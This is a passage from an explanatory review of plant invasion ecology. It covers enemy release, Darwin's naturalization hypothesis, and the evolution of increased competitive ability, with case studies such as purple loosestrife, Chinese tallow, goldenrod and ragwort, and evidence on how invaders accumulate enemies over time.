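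Damage is a poor guide to impact here too. Chinese tallow, an invasive tree, loses a smaller share of its leaves to herbivores than a native competitor does. When researchers kept herbivores off both, the invader turned out to suffer more, because it tolerated damage less well. Adaptation, in turn, can involve more than putting up with what a plant finds on arrival. Journal of Ecology Blog's *A global invasion and divergence in plant-pathogen interactions* (2026) describes horseweed, which grows on roadsides in Jordan and covers whole fields in China. It meets unfamiliar pathogens in its introduced range, and its roots seem to have evolved to resist them, so that the pathogens build up in the soil around the root. ("Do invaders evolve less defence and more growth?" deals with evolved changes in defence.)

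Seven contexts alter the three factors, according to Brian and Catford:

- time since introduction (see "How invaders gain new enemies over time");
- the availability of resources such as nutrients;
- how closely the introduced species is related to native ones;
- asynchronicity between host and enemy, meaning that the two are out of step in time;
- the number of introduction events;
- the type of enemy;
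- the strength of the trade-off between growth and defence, meaning how much growth a host gives up to defend itself.

Brian and Catford report that over 80% of meta-analyses ignore contexts that can alter their findings, and they re-analysed a recent synthesis of enemy release to demonstrate the problem. If, hypothetically, attack abroad is 30% of the home level for plants on rich soil and 100% for plants on poor soil, the log ratios are −1.20 and 0. Their average of −0.60 corresponds to attack at 55% of the home level, which describes neither group.

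A framework with three factors and seven contexts can explain almost any result after the fact, so its value depends on what it predicts beforehand. Xirocostas and colleagues found that one of the seven contexts, time since introduction, did not predict release among their 16 European plants in Australia. Even if each context had only two settings, there would be 128 combinations, too many for a study of 16 species to show much about how the contexts work together.

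### Native relatives

Relatedness has the longest history of the seven. Charles Darwin proposed in 1859 that a newcomer is less likely to establish itself where it has close relatives, which ecologists call *Darwin's naturalization hypothesis*. The usual explanation is that relatives compete for similar resources, but enemies provide another. Insects and fungi tend to attack groups of related plants, so they will soon attack a new thistle in a country with many thistles, while a plant with no relatives nearby may escape attack for longer. Mitchell and colleagues report that the available data support this for both pathogens and insects.

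In the soil experiments, invaders grew 44% less in live soil from native plants of their own genus than in sterile soil, a reduction clearly different from zero. In soil from distant relatives they grew about 55% more, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be negative. Native and non-invasive plants showed no significant trend with relatedness. Liu and colleagues suggest that planting native relatives after clearing an invader might make it harder for the invader to return.

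The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Abundance, origin, and phylogeny of plants do not predict community‐level patterns*, a field study of plant diseases, found no difference in pathogens between native and introduced hosts, despite good statistical power. The most severely diseased plant in the sample was white sweet clover, an introduced species. Many of the pathogens occur worldwide, so they may have arrived with their hosts or already been present. Where most pathogens are global, an introduced plant leaves few of them behind, and having no native relatives should make little difference.

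Relatives can also be a good sign, because a place where they do well probably has a climate and soil that suit the newcomer. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier study may reconcile the two effects, since close relatives could make it easier for a newcomer to establish while distant ones let it grow better afterwards. Scale also seems to matter. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which plants did better among unrelated neighbours within small areas but among related ones across larger areas.

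In community comparisons, researchers often pair an introduced plant with a native of the same genus so that the two are alike in other ways. But introduced plants with such close native relatives are the most likely to have picked up enemies from them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore regard these comparisons as conservative tests that probably understate release for introduced plants in general.

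### Fast growers from rich soils

The *resource–enemy release hypothesis*, which Dana Blumenthal proposed in 2005 and developed in 2006, combines two more of the seven contexts, resources and the trade-off between growth and defence. Plants adapted to rich soil can easily replace lost leaves, so they do better to grow fast than to build strong defences. Plants adapted to poor soil can't replace leaves as easily, so they protect them with tough or bitter tissue. Enemies therefore do more damage to fast growers at home, and fast growers gain more by escaping them. If a fast grower also lands on fertilised or disturbed ground, it benefits from the extra resources and the missing enemies at once.

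In 2009 Blumenthal and colleagues tested part of this on 243 European plants established in the United States. Plants from moist or nitrogen-rich habitats had more recorded pathogens in Europe than plants from dry or poor ones, and they had also left more of them behind. Some of the second difference is arithmetic, because if every plant loses three-quarters of its pathogens, one with 20 loses 15 and one with four loses three. That doesn't undermine the hypothesis, which is that some plants have more pathogens to lose, but the study counted pathogens and did not measure how much harm they did.

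The soil experiments bear on the first step of the argument. Liu and colleagues looked at specific root length, the length of root a plant grows per gram of root material. It is high in plants that take up resources quickly through thin roots that need little material. Native plants with thinner roots benefited less from soil organisms or suffered more from them, as the hypothesis predicts. Invaders showed no such relationship. Liu and colleagues suggest that escape had freed invaders from the trade-off, but they concede that they might have missed a relationship because they had so few invasive species.

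If poorly defended plants gain most from escaping their enemies, leaf defences should predict how much release a plant experiences, but the ten traits that Xirocostas and colleagues tested did not. Rich soil doesn't reliably favour introduced plants either. *Soil nutrient limitation and natural enemies promote the establishment of alien species* cites a meta-analysis in which introduced plants used added nitrogen better than natives did, and studies in which extra nutrients held introduced plants back. The finding in its title is the opposite of what Blumenthal's hypothesis predicts for both nutrients and enemies.

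Fast growth might also help invaders without any escape. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* describes an experiment in which introduced plants came to dominate even though they gathered herbivores and shared them with their neighbours. *When the novelty wears off* proposes that fast-growing invaders feed large numbers of generalist enemies, which then do more harm to slower-growing natives. This account and Blumenthal's both predict that fast growers will be the most successful invaders, so a correlation between growth and invasion can't distinguish them. Removing enemies in the native range could distinguish them, because only Blumenthal's hypothesis requires fast growers to benefit most from the removal.

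## Do invaders evolve less defence and more growth?

In Blumenthal's hypothesis, plants already have fast growth and weak defence when they arrive. In 1995 the ecologists Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold proposed that introduced plants evolve after arrival to grow more and defend themselves less, because the insects that made defence worthwhile are missing. They called this the *evolution of increased competitive ability*, or EICA. It is one route to compensatory release, the slow gain from no longer putting resources into defences against absent enemies. It might also explain why many invaders stay inconspicuous for a long time before they spread.

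### How natural selection could weaken a defence

The evolution of increased competitive ability (EICA) hypothesis assumes that a plant's resources are limited. *The Search for Patterns or What Determines the Increased Competitive Ability* (Blossey 1996) lists their uses as maintenance, growth, storage, reproduction and defence. A plant that makes less of a bitter compound has more left for stems and seeds. In the native range, this advantage is outweighed because specialist insects eat poorly defended plants. Where those insects are absent, plants that inherit weaker defences leave more offspring.

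Fenbush, the invented shrub whose bitter leaves protect it from a leaf beetle, can show how fast this might happen. A bitter fenbush sets 1,000 seeds. A plant that inherits mild leaves saves the cost of the compound and could set 1,200, but at home the beetles damage it so badly that it sets only 600. Mild plants therefore stay rare. (The weevil eats 60% of the seeds of both types, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

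Now suppose that settlers take fenbush overseas without the beetle, and that one plant in every 100 is mild. Mild plants set 1.2 times as many seeds as bitter ones, so the ratio of mild to bitter plants starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a fifth each generation, reaching 1.2ⁿ ÷ 99 after *n* generations. Mild plants make up 6% of the population after 10 generations, 28% after 20, 71% after 30 and 94% after 40.

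The speed of evolution depends on how much the defence reduces seed production. If mild plants set only 1,020 seeds instead of 1,200, they need about 230 generations to become the majority. Selection also depends on how completely the plants have escaped their enemies. If a local insect eats a sixth of the seeds of mild plants, their 1,200 seeds fall to 1,000, and they have no advantage.

Blossey draws two predictions from the argument. When plants from both ranges are raised under identical conditions, those from the introduced range should grow more above ground. Specialist insects from the native range should also do better on them.

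EICA alone doesn't explain why most introduced plants remain harmless. Blossey estimates that about 1% cause serious problems, and adds the *historic herbivore pressure hypothesis* to explain why so few do. Plants that insects attack heavily at home put a lot of resources into defence, which they can redirect into growth when the insects are gone. Plants that insects mostly ignore have little to redirect, so Blossey expects them to benefit less. This could explain claim 5, but it conflicts with Blumenthal's explanation, in which weakly defended plants benefit most.

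### Growing both populations in one garden

Comparing an invader with the native plants around it can't test EICA. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* describes a comparison of 47 pairs of plants in China, in which the invaders had weaker structural defences than native or non-invasive plants. The invaders may have evolved weaker defences in China, or they may have had them before they arrived. To find out which, researchers have to compare the invader with its own relatives in the native range.

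Differences between native and introduced populations measured in the field may not be genetic. The same plant grows taller in a wet, fertile ditch than on a dry bank, and many plants make more of a toxin after an insect bites them. Growing both populations under the same conditions in a common garden removes these responses, so any difference that remains should be inherited.

Blossey and Nötzold tested their idea on purple loosestrife, a Eurasian wetland plant that reached North America in the early 1800s. It forms large stands there that shut out other species, while in Europe it is a regular but minor member of mixed vegetation. Blossey and Nötzold grew plants from Ithaca, New York, beside plants from Lucelle, Switzerland. The Ithaca plants grew larger, and specialist insects did better on them.

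One population can't represent a whole continent, so Blossey repeated the test with 13 populations from Europe, 22 from North America and one from Australia. He planted five seedlings from each population in the bed of a drained pond. Leaf beetles of a European species already established at the site flew onto the plants. For a month, the researchers examined every plant each day or two, counted the beetles and removed them.

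With few exceptions, the American and Australian plants grew more than the European ones. The beetles preferred the American plants even per gram, so the plants' larger size does not fully explain the preference. Blossey notes that this preference indicates how well insects would grow on the plants but does not test it directly.

The statistics overstate the strength of this evidence because they treat every plant as an independent sample. Seedlings from one marsh share much of their ancestry, so five of them provide little more information about a continent's plants than one does. The test used 148 plants from only 35 European and American populations. The difference in size was so large that it would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis. The difference in beetles per gram might not, because it had about a 3% probability of arising by chance even when every plant was counted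 as independent.

A common garden also can't show why two populations differ. The founders of an introduced population may already have differed from the average plant in the native range. Two European populations in the loosestrife test, from Montpellier and Wetter, grew unusually well. Blossey suggests that they were young populations in which insects had not yet removed the poorly defended plants. If the founders of American loosestrife came from populations like these, though, the American plants would have been large from the start. People may also have picked vigorous plants to ship.

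Chance alone should make the founders smaller than average as often as larger. But researchers mostly study introduced species that became invasive, and species with vigorous founders are more likely to become invasive. An average over many invaders could therefore show increased growth even if none had evolved after arriving.

Invasive plants are best compared with the population their founders came from, but researchers often don't know which population that was. Seeds can also carry the effects of the mother plant's surroundings. A plant in a rich marsh may put more reserves into each seed, so its seedlings get a better start in any garden. Researchers can remove most of this effect by raising one generation in the garden and testing the next. Blossey sowed seeds collected in the wild but let the plants grow for about a year, which gives such a head start time to fade.

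Differences in climate between the ranges can also produce results that look like EICA. Suppose that in both Europe and America, a species grows 3 cm taller for every degree of latitude closer to the equator its seeds come from. If the European seeds come from 52°N on average and the American seeds from 42°N, the American plants will be 30 cm taller in the garden, even though plants from the same latitude on the two continents wouldn't differ. Ithaca is about five degrees south of Lucelle. Felker-Quinn, Schweitzer and Bailey (2013), in *Meta-analysis reveals evolution in invasive plant species*, report that for some invaders, increased growth that seemed to support EICA was more closely related to latitude.

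### Chinese tallow

At first sight, Chinese tallow, a tree that has invaded the south-eastern United States, fits EICA better than most species. Earlier experiments suggested that American trees had evolved to grow faster and resist herbivores less. In *Reduced resistance of invasive varieties of the alien tree Sapium sebiferum*, Siemann and Rogers (2003) found in the laboratory that the invasive trees were less resistant to a generalist herbivore.

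Researchers tested the defences of tallow trees in a laboratory because a loss of defence can go unnoticed in the field. If hardly any insects in Texas eat tallow, well-defended and poorly defended trees will both have almost intact leaves. The difference shows only when researchers put herbivores on both.

*An experimental test of the EICA hypothesis in multiple ranges* extended the test to gardens in China, Hawaii and Texas, where the researchers suppressed insects on some trees and not on others. The invasive populations outperformed the native ones whether or not the researchers suppressed the insects. If tallow had given up defences to grow faster, insects should have reduced the invasive trees' lead, especially in China, where the tree's natural enemies live. The results support the growth half of EICA, but the invasive trees don't seem to have lost a defence that mattered. They may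 still be easier to eat, as in the laboratory, and grow well enough to make up the loss.

The result also depends on the soil in the garden. *Conspecific Plasticity and Invasion* describes an experiment with tallow from four American states and from southern and northern China. The invasive populations did better than the native ones only when the soil contained little salt. A garden on a salty coast would therefore have given no evidence that tallow had evolved greater vigour, though an inland garden would have.

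### Twelve years without insects

Uesugi and Kessler (2013), in *Herbivore exclusion drives the evolution of plant competitiveness via increased allelopathy*, avoided most of these problems by removing the enemies experimentally. They used tall goldenrod in its native North America, where researchers had sprayed half of a set of plots with insecticide for 12 years and left the others unsprayed. Both groups therefore had the same climate and the same kind of founders. Uesugi and Kessler then grew plants from both sets of plots together in a common garden.

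Plants from the sprayed plots had become better competitors against Kentucky bluegrass, but not against other goldenrods. They also made more polyacetylenes in their roots, and the main one poisons bluegrass but not goldenrod. Ecologists call it *allelopathy* when a plant's chemicals harm its neighbours.

An earlier conference report on the same plants by Uesugi, Bode and Kessler (2010), in *Relaxation of herbivory selects for higher interference competitive ability in Solidago altissima*, helps to show how much the toxin matters. The plants from sprayed plots grew faster when they had no competitors. The researchers then added activated carbon, which neutralised the toxin, to pots where the plants did have a competitor. Without their toxin, the plants from sprayed plots competed worse than the others. Faster growth alone did not make them better competitors. (The conference report suggested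 an advantage against other goldenrods too, which the 2013 experiment did not confirm.)

Bossdorf (2013), in *Enemy release and evolution of increased competitive ability*, called the experiment "at last, a smoking gun!" The experiment is the most direct evidence that escape from insects can, by itself, make a plant evolve into a stronger competitor. Twelve years is a short time for a perennial that spreads by underground stems, so the change probably came mainly from some existing genotypes displacing others. This kind of selection works quickly, but only if the population already contains more competitive genotypes, and a population with few founders may lack them.

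The experiment gives more support to EICA's prediction that plants freed from their enemies become better competitors than to its claim that they do so by reducing their defences. Uesugi and Kessler (2016), in *Herbivore release drives parallel patterns of evolutionary divergence in invasive plant phenotypes*, compared plants from the sprayed plots with goldenrod in Japan, which has lived relatively free of its insects for about 100 years. Japanese plants made more root toxin and competed better against bluegrass than plants from Minnesota and New York, and plants from sprayed plots differed from those in unsprayed plots in the same ways. Neither group had become less resistant to the beetle tested, though their leaf chemistry had changed in ways that may affect other insects.

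A trade-off between defence and competitive ability can be hard to detect when some plants have more resources than others. Suppose two goldenrods each divide their resources equally between leaf defences and root toxins, but one has 20 units and the other has 10. The first plant has more of both, so defence and toxin seem to rise together, even though each unit can be used for only one of them. Uesugi, Connallon and colleagues (2017), in *Relaxation of herbivore-mediated selection drives the evolution of genetic covariances*, found that in goldenrods that had evolved without insects, genotypes with more of the defence chemicals tended to have less of the chemicals used in competition. This pattern was hidden in populations exposed to insects. They suggest that differences in how many resources each plant acquires may explain why.

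Other experiments that removed herbivores gave conflicting results on which traits change. Felker-Quinn and colleagues cite one on evening primrose, in which spraying insecticide reduced the frequency of some defence compounds within a few generations, as EICA predicts. *Contemporary evolution of plant growth rate* (2013) reported nearly the opposite of what EICA predicts after 26 years without rabbits. Plant growth rate fell by 30%, while defence chemicals, tolerance of damage and competitive ability did not change. The proposed explanation is that fast growth was the defence against heavy grazing, because a plant that regrows quickly survives being eaten, and that it lost its advantage once the rabbits were gone. Under EICA, growth and defence compete for the same resources, but where growth is the defence, escape from herbivores should lead to slower growth.

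### Cheap toxins and costly defences

Another weakness of the original EICA hypothesis is that introduced plants may lose their specialist enemies but usually still meet generalists. In *The enemy release and EICA hypothesis revisited*, Joshi and Vrieling (2005) worked out how natural selection should act when only the specialists are gone.

Many plant toxins deter generalist herbivores but attract specialists. Ragwort, a weed native to Eurasia, makes pyrrolizidine alkaloids, which are poisonous to livestock and most insects. The cinnabar moth, a specialist, has adapted to them. The alkaloids stimulate it to lay eggs, and its caterpillars can taste them and feed for longer when they are present. In ragwort's native range, generalists therefore select for more alkaloid and specialists for less, so the plants should evolve an intermediate level.

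When people carry ragwort to a country without cinnabar moths, selection against alkaloids stops but selection for them continues. Joshi and Vrieling predicted that toxins against generalists should therefore increase. Specialists already tolerate these toxins, so plants have to defend themselves against specialists in another way, for example by making their leaves hard to digest. This takes large amounts of the defensive substances, which use up a lot of the plant's resources, and the plant needs less of them once the specialists are gone. If this frees more resources than the extra toxin uses, the plant has more left for growth. Ecologists call this the *shifting defence hypothesis*.

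Joshi and Vrieling tested this in climate-controlled rooms by growing ragwort from 13 native populations and from 16 invasive populations in North America, Australia and New Zealand. They grew a similar set in an outdoor garden at Leiden in the Netherlands. They put caterpillars of a generalist moth and of the cinnabar moth on the plants, and let females of another generalist moth choose which leaves to lay eggs on.

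Leaves of the invasive plants contained 3.84 milligrams of alkaloid per gram of dry weight, 90% more than the 2.02 milligrams in native plants. The invasive plants were better protected against generalists but more vulnerable to specialists, and they grew and reproduced more. Making the toxin can be considered a small demand on the plant because the extra alkaloid is less than 0.2% of the leaf's dry weight, although a gram of alkaloid may take more energy and nitrogen to make than a gram of ordinary leaf.

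Ragwort has two main chemical types. All the invasive populations belonged to one type, but only about half of the native populations did, so the invaders probably descend from that type. Comparing them with all native plants would therefore mix inherited differences between the types with changes since introduction. Joshi and Vrieling partly accounted for differences in source populations by also comparing the invaders with only native plants of the same type.

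There is less direct evidence that invaders lose defences that take many resources to produce. Cinnabar caterpillars may have done better on invasive ragwort simply because it contains more of the alkaloids that stimulate feeding. Joshi and Vrieling, quoted on the website Invasive Plants Western USA, inferred that native ragwort must also have had other defences against the moth, which the invasive plants had lost. One of these defences may be scent. When caterpillars chew native ragwort, it releases much more of certain scents than invasive ragwort does, and a parasitoid wasp that attacks the caterpillars is more attracted to it. It remains unclear whether losing such defences saved ragwort enough resources to account for its extra growth.

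Other species don't follow ragwort's pattern. The hypothesis predicts that invaders will be more resistant to generalists, but the invasive tallow trees were less resistant to one. Hull-Sanders, Clare and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the evolution of increased competitive ability (EICA) hypothesis*, found that giant goldenrod had lost defence against generalists but not against specialists, the reverse of the prediction. The difference might depend on which generalists a plant meets in its new range, because a plant that meets few of them would be under little pressure to keep any toxins.

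### What the meta-analyses found

Felker-Quinn and colleagues combined 27 studies with 347 comparisons between native and introduced populations of the same species. They included only studies that grew native and introduced populations under the same conditions and used at least two populations from each range, which would exclude Blossey and Nötzold's first loosestrife test. They split EICA into six predictions about the introduced populations.

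| Prediction for introduced populations | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker chemical and physical leaf defences | No overall difference |
| Herbivores grow and survive better on them | No overall difference |
| Herbivores damage them more | No overall difference |
| They grow more | Supported, in plants grown without controlled competition |
| They reproduce more | No overall difference |
| They do better against competitors | No overall difference, but only five studies |

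The average results for defence combine two opposite patterns. Herbivores that live only in the native range did worse on native populations than on introduced ones and damaged the native populations less, which suggests that introduced populations had lost some defence against their old enemies, as EICA predicts. But herbivores found in both ranges, including insects imported as control agents, damaged introduced populations less than native ones. Felker-Quinn and colleagues suggest that plants may evolve new resistance when their enemies rejoin them, as wild parsnip did after its webworm reached North America by accident.

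Specialist insects also tended to do better on introduced plants and generalists worse, as the shifting defence hypothesis predicts, but the difference was too uncertain to establish. Another meta-analysis, focused on resistance and tolerance, found strong support for the hypothesis.

Felker-Quinn and colleagues also concluded that evolution after introduction is common, even though it rarely takes the form EICA predicts. Part of this conclusion rests on a doubtful calculation. Their usual effect size is

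*z* = ½ ln ((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the correlation between a plant's range and the trait. It is zero when the ranges don't differ, positive when introduced plants have more of the trait, and negative when they have less. To test whether the ranges differed in any direction, they made all the values positive and checked whether the average was above zero.

That average will be above zero even if the plants haven't evolved. Suppose plants from the two ranges are identical and each experiment has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The values will scatter around zero and average close to zero. Without the minus signs, they will average about 0.24, which will appear highly significant with hundreds of comparisons. The calculation therefore can't separate evolution from noise, and neither can Felker-Quinn and colleagues' check for unpublished studies.

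The finding that differences in leaf defence varied strongly between species supports the conclusion better. Felker-Quinn and colleagues also cite a study of dried specimens collected in New South Wales over about 150 years, in which 70% of 23 introduced annual plants had changed in height or leaf form. Most of those that changed in height had become shorter, perhaps to save water in a dry climate. Specimens from the wild can't show how much of this change was evolution and how much was a direct response to the conditions, but EICA doesn't predict a trend towards shorter plants.

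A later synthesis, *A meta analysis of the evolution of increased competitive ability* (2018), was more favourable to the hypothesis. It included only studies that had measured both resistance to herbivores and some aspect of fitness or competitive ability, because EICA predicts a trade-off between them. Of its 30 publications, 14 were too recent for the earlier meta-analysis. It found general support for EICA, with herbivores doing better on introduced populations, higher fitness in those populations, and evidence of a trade-off. Support was strongest when researchers measured herbivore performance and weakest when they measured the plants' resistance traits.

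This last result suggests one reason why the two syntheses differ. Less tannin in a leaf may make no difference to the local caterpillars if they aren't sensitive to it, or if the plant has replaced it with a compound that nobody measured. Letting insects eat the leaf tests all its defences at once, though only against those insects. This difference in method can't be the whole reason, because the earlier meta-analysis found no overall difference in insect performance either. The choice of insects probably matters too, since the clearest signs of lost defence in that meta-analysis came from insects confined to the native range.

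The fall in defence is the step in EICA that fails most often. Felker-Quinn and colleagues found no general reduction in defence across 176 comparisons, far more than they had for competition. Introduced plants often grow larger in a garden, but they can do this without losing defences, and *No difference in the competitive ability of introduced and native Trifolium provenances* cites some that are both larger and better defended than their relatives at home. The most likely reason is that few introduced plants live without enemies, so a general loss of defence is rarely the best response. Some defences may also use too few resources for their loss to make much difference, as in the fenbush that gained only 20 seeds.

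Few studies have directly measured competitive ability, the trait in the hypothesis's name. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which only 10 of 58 EICA studies did so. Most used size or growth rate instead, but a plant that grows large in its own pot may still lose to a neighbour in a crowded meadow. The paper's own experiment on clovers found no difference in competitive ability between introduced and native populations, whichever range the soil organisms came from. Joshi and Vrieling mention cases in which invasive populations competed less well than native ones.

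Atwood and Meyerson (2011), in *Beyond EICA*, argue that 15 years of conflicting results point to selection pressures other than the absence of specialist enemies. They highlight a neglected alternative, the *evolution of reduced competitive ability*. If an introduced species meets less competition than it did at home, for instance on ground that people keep disturbing, individuals that invest less in competing may produce more seeds. The species could then become very abundant even as its competitive ability declines.

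### Evolution over time

Garden comparisons usually treat the introduced range as one group, though some populations may be 20 years old and others 200. A young population at the edge of the invaded area may have few enemies and mostly native neighbours, while an old one may have acquired enemies and grow mainly among its own species. If selection reverses as a population ages, an average over both could show no change even though the plants have evolved first in one direction and then in the other.

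*Effect of residence time on trait evolution in invasive plants* (2024) combined studies that compared introduced populations of different ages. Researchers had proposed that growth, competitive ability and dispersal would decline in older populations as the advantages of being new wore off, and that defence against herbivores would increase. Most of the traits changed with time since introduction, but only growth changed in a consistent direction, and it increased rather than declined. One suggested reason is that plants in old, dense stands compete mainly with their own species, which favours size. An invader might therefore stay dominant even after it has lost the benefit of arriving without enemies.

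Time matters partly because enemies can return. Yi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Specialist reassociation and residence time modulate the evolution of defense*, conclude from a meta-analysis that both the return of specialists and the time since introduction affect how invasive plants' defences evolve. In ragwort, this might happen within decades. Joshi and Vrieling collected some of their invasive plants in places where people had released cinnabar moths and other specialist insects 25 to 30 years earlier. If alkaloids attract the moth, its return should favour plants with less of them, and alkaloid levels in those populations did show a trend back down.

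## How invaders gain new enemies over time

Ragwort got the cinnabar moth back because people released the moth. Introduced species also gain enemies without human help, a process called *enemy accumulation*. If enemies build up enough over time to reduce an invader's numbers, enemy release is temporary, and a species that spread under light attack should eventually slow down or decline. Ecologists have much better evidence that enemies build up than that they cause invaders to decline.

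### Three routes to a new enemy

Resident generalists can attack a newcomer as soon as they find it, if they are willing to try it.

Resident enemies that can't attack an introduced species at first may adapt to it. For example, a fungus that lives on a native grass may be unable to infect an introduced one, but it releases enormous numbers of spores, and a few may carry a mutation that lets them grow on the new host. Their descendants then have plenty of food and little competition.

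Old enemies can also arrive later, in shipments of plants, soil or timber. Black locust, a North American tree, is widely planted in Europe. Mally, Ward and colleagues (2021) point out in *Non-native plant drives the spatial dynamics of its herbivores* that insects specialising on such a plant may follow it from its native range and reduce its advantage. According to *When the novelty wears off*, this is probably most common for species from nearby or well-connected regions and for plants that are often traded.

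These routes can operate together. The fall armyworm, an American moth whose caterpillars damage maize, recently invaded Africa. Within three years it had pathogens from its native range and others that had spread to it from African moths, according to research described in *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*. The native-range pathogens partly undid the loss of old enemies (claim 2), and the African ones count against the assumption that resident enemies don't replace the lost ones (claim 3).

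An invader with a wide range gains enemies faster by all three routes because it meets more species. Suppose that on each square kilometre a plant occupies, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a resident fungus becomes able to infect it. A plant confined to 10 square kilometres has about a 10% chance of gaining such an enemy in a century. A plant covering 1,000 square kilometres has about a 10% chance every year and will almost certainly gain one within 50 years.

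High density helps a new enemy persist. A small founding population can lose its diseases because it is below the density they need to persist, but it loses this protection once it becomes abundant. *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations* (Goss, Kendig and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in crowded plants but notes exceptions. Insects that carry disease can seek out even rare plants, and wheat in widely spaced rows has suffered more from one fungal disease than wheat in narrow rows. Native relatives of the invader should also help new enemies persist, as in the enemy version of Darwin's naturalization hypothesis.

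### How fast the number of enemies rises

In 2010, Mitchell and colleagues published an analysis of 124 European plants in the United States. After accounting for research effort, range size and use in agriculture, they estimated that plants introduced 400 years ago had about six times as many pathogen species as those introduced 40 years ago. Plants with the largest ranges had 21 times as many as those with the smallest. Plants that people had farmed had over five times as many as the others, probably because farmers grow them densely over large areas.

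A sixfold rise over 360 years is equivalent to about 64% more pathogens per century, which is slow compared with an invasion. A population that grows by a fifth each year, as the area of *Clidemia* did on Oahu, multiplies about 95-fold in 25 years, while the number of pathogens would rise by about 13%. Accumulation at this pace would rarely stop a plant from spreading, though it could matter once the plant is common. A single very damaging pathogen could matter much sooner.

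After 400 years, introduced plants still had 60% fewer pathogens than in their native range, and the increase in pathogens showed no sign of levelling off. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this may take roughly a thousand years.

Schulte, Wahl and Staude (2025) found in *Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness With Time* that introduced plants in Europe caught up much sooner. They used a database that Willem Ellis compiled over 25 years, with 127,032 records linking 26,140 kinds of small plant enemy to 12,183 kinds of plant. Most of these enemies, such as leaf miners, gall-forming insects, mites and disease-causing fungi, live in or on plant tissue. The database excludes free-feeding insects such as most caterpillars.

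| | Non-woody plants | Woody plants |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy species on an average native | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Enemy species on an average introduced plant | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Increase for a range ten times larger | 65% | 103% |
| Increase for each century since introduction | 25% | 38% |
| Years until an introduced plant matches the average native | 306 | 180 |

The last three rows come from 942 introduced species for which the team had all the necessary data.

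The European and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different benchmarks. Schulte and colleagues compared introduced plants with the natives around them, while Mitchell and colleagues compared each plant with the same species in its native range. Suppose a plant has 20 enemies at home, arrives with two and gains three more. It then has about as many enemies as the average native in Europe, but still 75% fewer than at home.

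The new enemies also differ from the ones the plants lost. Schulte and colleagues studied introduced plants widespread enough to have as many enemies as natives. Enemies of the non-woody ones lived on an average of 30 plant species, compared with 15 for enemies of natives. For woody plants, the averages were 29 and 12. Plants that had been in Europe longer showed no clear shift towards specialists. Most of the new enemies are therefore generalists, and an introduced plant can have as many enemies as a native while still lacking the specialists that may have limited it in its native range.

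Range size predicted the number of enemies best, accounting for 11% of the variation on its own, compared with 3.5% for time since introduction. Native relatives made almost no difference. Non-woody introduced plants had about 2.7 enemy species if they shared a genus with a European native, 2.9 if they shared only a family and 2.8 if they shared neither. This contradicts the usual expectation, but relatives may still matter within a region, because the team counted a plant as having a relative if one grew anywhere in Europe, even if the two rarely met. *Long biogeographic separation corresponds with fewer herbivores on eastern Asian plants* (2026) reports that Asian plants in eastern North America have fewer herbivores the longer their lineages have been separated from the American flora.

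Plants from regions closer to Europe also had more enemies. Schulte and colleagues put the difference between the nearest and farthest origins at 46% for non-woody plants and 67% for woody ones. These figures appear too low, because they converted base-10 logarithmic slopes as if they were natural logarithms. Converted correctly, the slopes imply about 2.2 and 3.1 times as many enemies. Plants from nearby regions should gain enemies more easily because insects and fungi that range across Europe and Asia may already have encountered them in their native range.

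Botanists study common plants more, which could produce the effect of range size even if those plants don't host more insects. Schulte and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated that part of the analysis for the well-studied German flora, but they did not repeat the analysis of time since introduction there. The database consists of feeding records, so it leaves out plants with no known enemies. If such plants are mostly recent arrivals, the true gap between old and new introductions is larger than the table indicates.

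### Does the harm rise too?

Extra enemy species may do little damage, so researchers also need to measure attack and growth. Hawkes (2007) found in *Are invaders moving targets?*, a meta-analysis of published studies, that release from both herbivores and pathogens was strong at first and disappeared with time, with most of the decline early on. According to *When the novelty wears off*, release in this analysis lasted as little as 50 years.

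Hawkes also grew native and introduced species of *Senecio*, the genus that includes ragwort, in one garden in Britain. Aphids and pathogens attacked the introduced species less than the natives. This release from enemies varied more from year to year in species introduced over 300 years ago than in recent arrivals. The old introductions in this garden therefore still had some advantage, but a less dependable one.

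In *Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species* (2010), Diez, Dickie and colleagues studied twelve introduced plants in New Zealand. A plant changes which organisms live in the soil around its roots, and this affects how well its own species grows there afterwards. Ecologists call this *plant–soil feedback*, and it is negative when a plant grows worse in soil that its own species has occupied. For example, if a plant grows to 10 grams in soil from elsewhere but only 7 grams in soil from its own patch, something in that soil has reduced its growth by 30%.

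Soil feedback was more negative for species that had been in New Zealand longer and for species that had spread more widely. This would be expected if harmful soil organisms built up over time, though feedback experiments usually don't identify those organisms, and other soil changes could contribute.

Negative soil feedback was weaker, however, for species that were locally abundant. Diez and colleagues suggest that species gather harmful interactions as they spread, which can limit their local numbers. A plant could therefore occupy a whole country while soil organisms kept it sparse in each place. The plants with the weakest feedback would be those that form dense stands, which people often call invasive.

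### Old invaders differ from new ones in more than age

Most of this evidence comes from comparing different species that arrived at different times. Using it to show change over time means assuming that plants introduced in 1990 will eventually have about as many enemies as those introduced in 1700 have now, which may be wrong. Suppose five medicinal herbs arrived from a neighbouring region in 1700 and five garden shrubs arrived from another continent in 1990. Each herb gained six local enemies within a year, and each shrub gained two. A graph of enemies against time since introduction would show a threefold rise over nearly three centuries, although no plant gained an enemy after its first year.

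Comparing old and recent introductions can also underestimate how many enemies plants gain over time. Plants that arrived in 1700 and died out are not in today's surveys. If enemies killed many of those plants, the survivors are the ones that enemies harmed least, and the old introductions will seem to have gained fewer enemies than a typical plant would.

Researchers can account for known differences between older and newer introductions. In the American analysis, time since introduction was unrelated to range size or agricultural use, so neither can explain the effect of time. Schulte and colleagues included range size, distance and native relatives in the same statistical model as time. But no analysis can adjust for every difference between the plants people shipped in 1700 and those they ship now.

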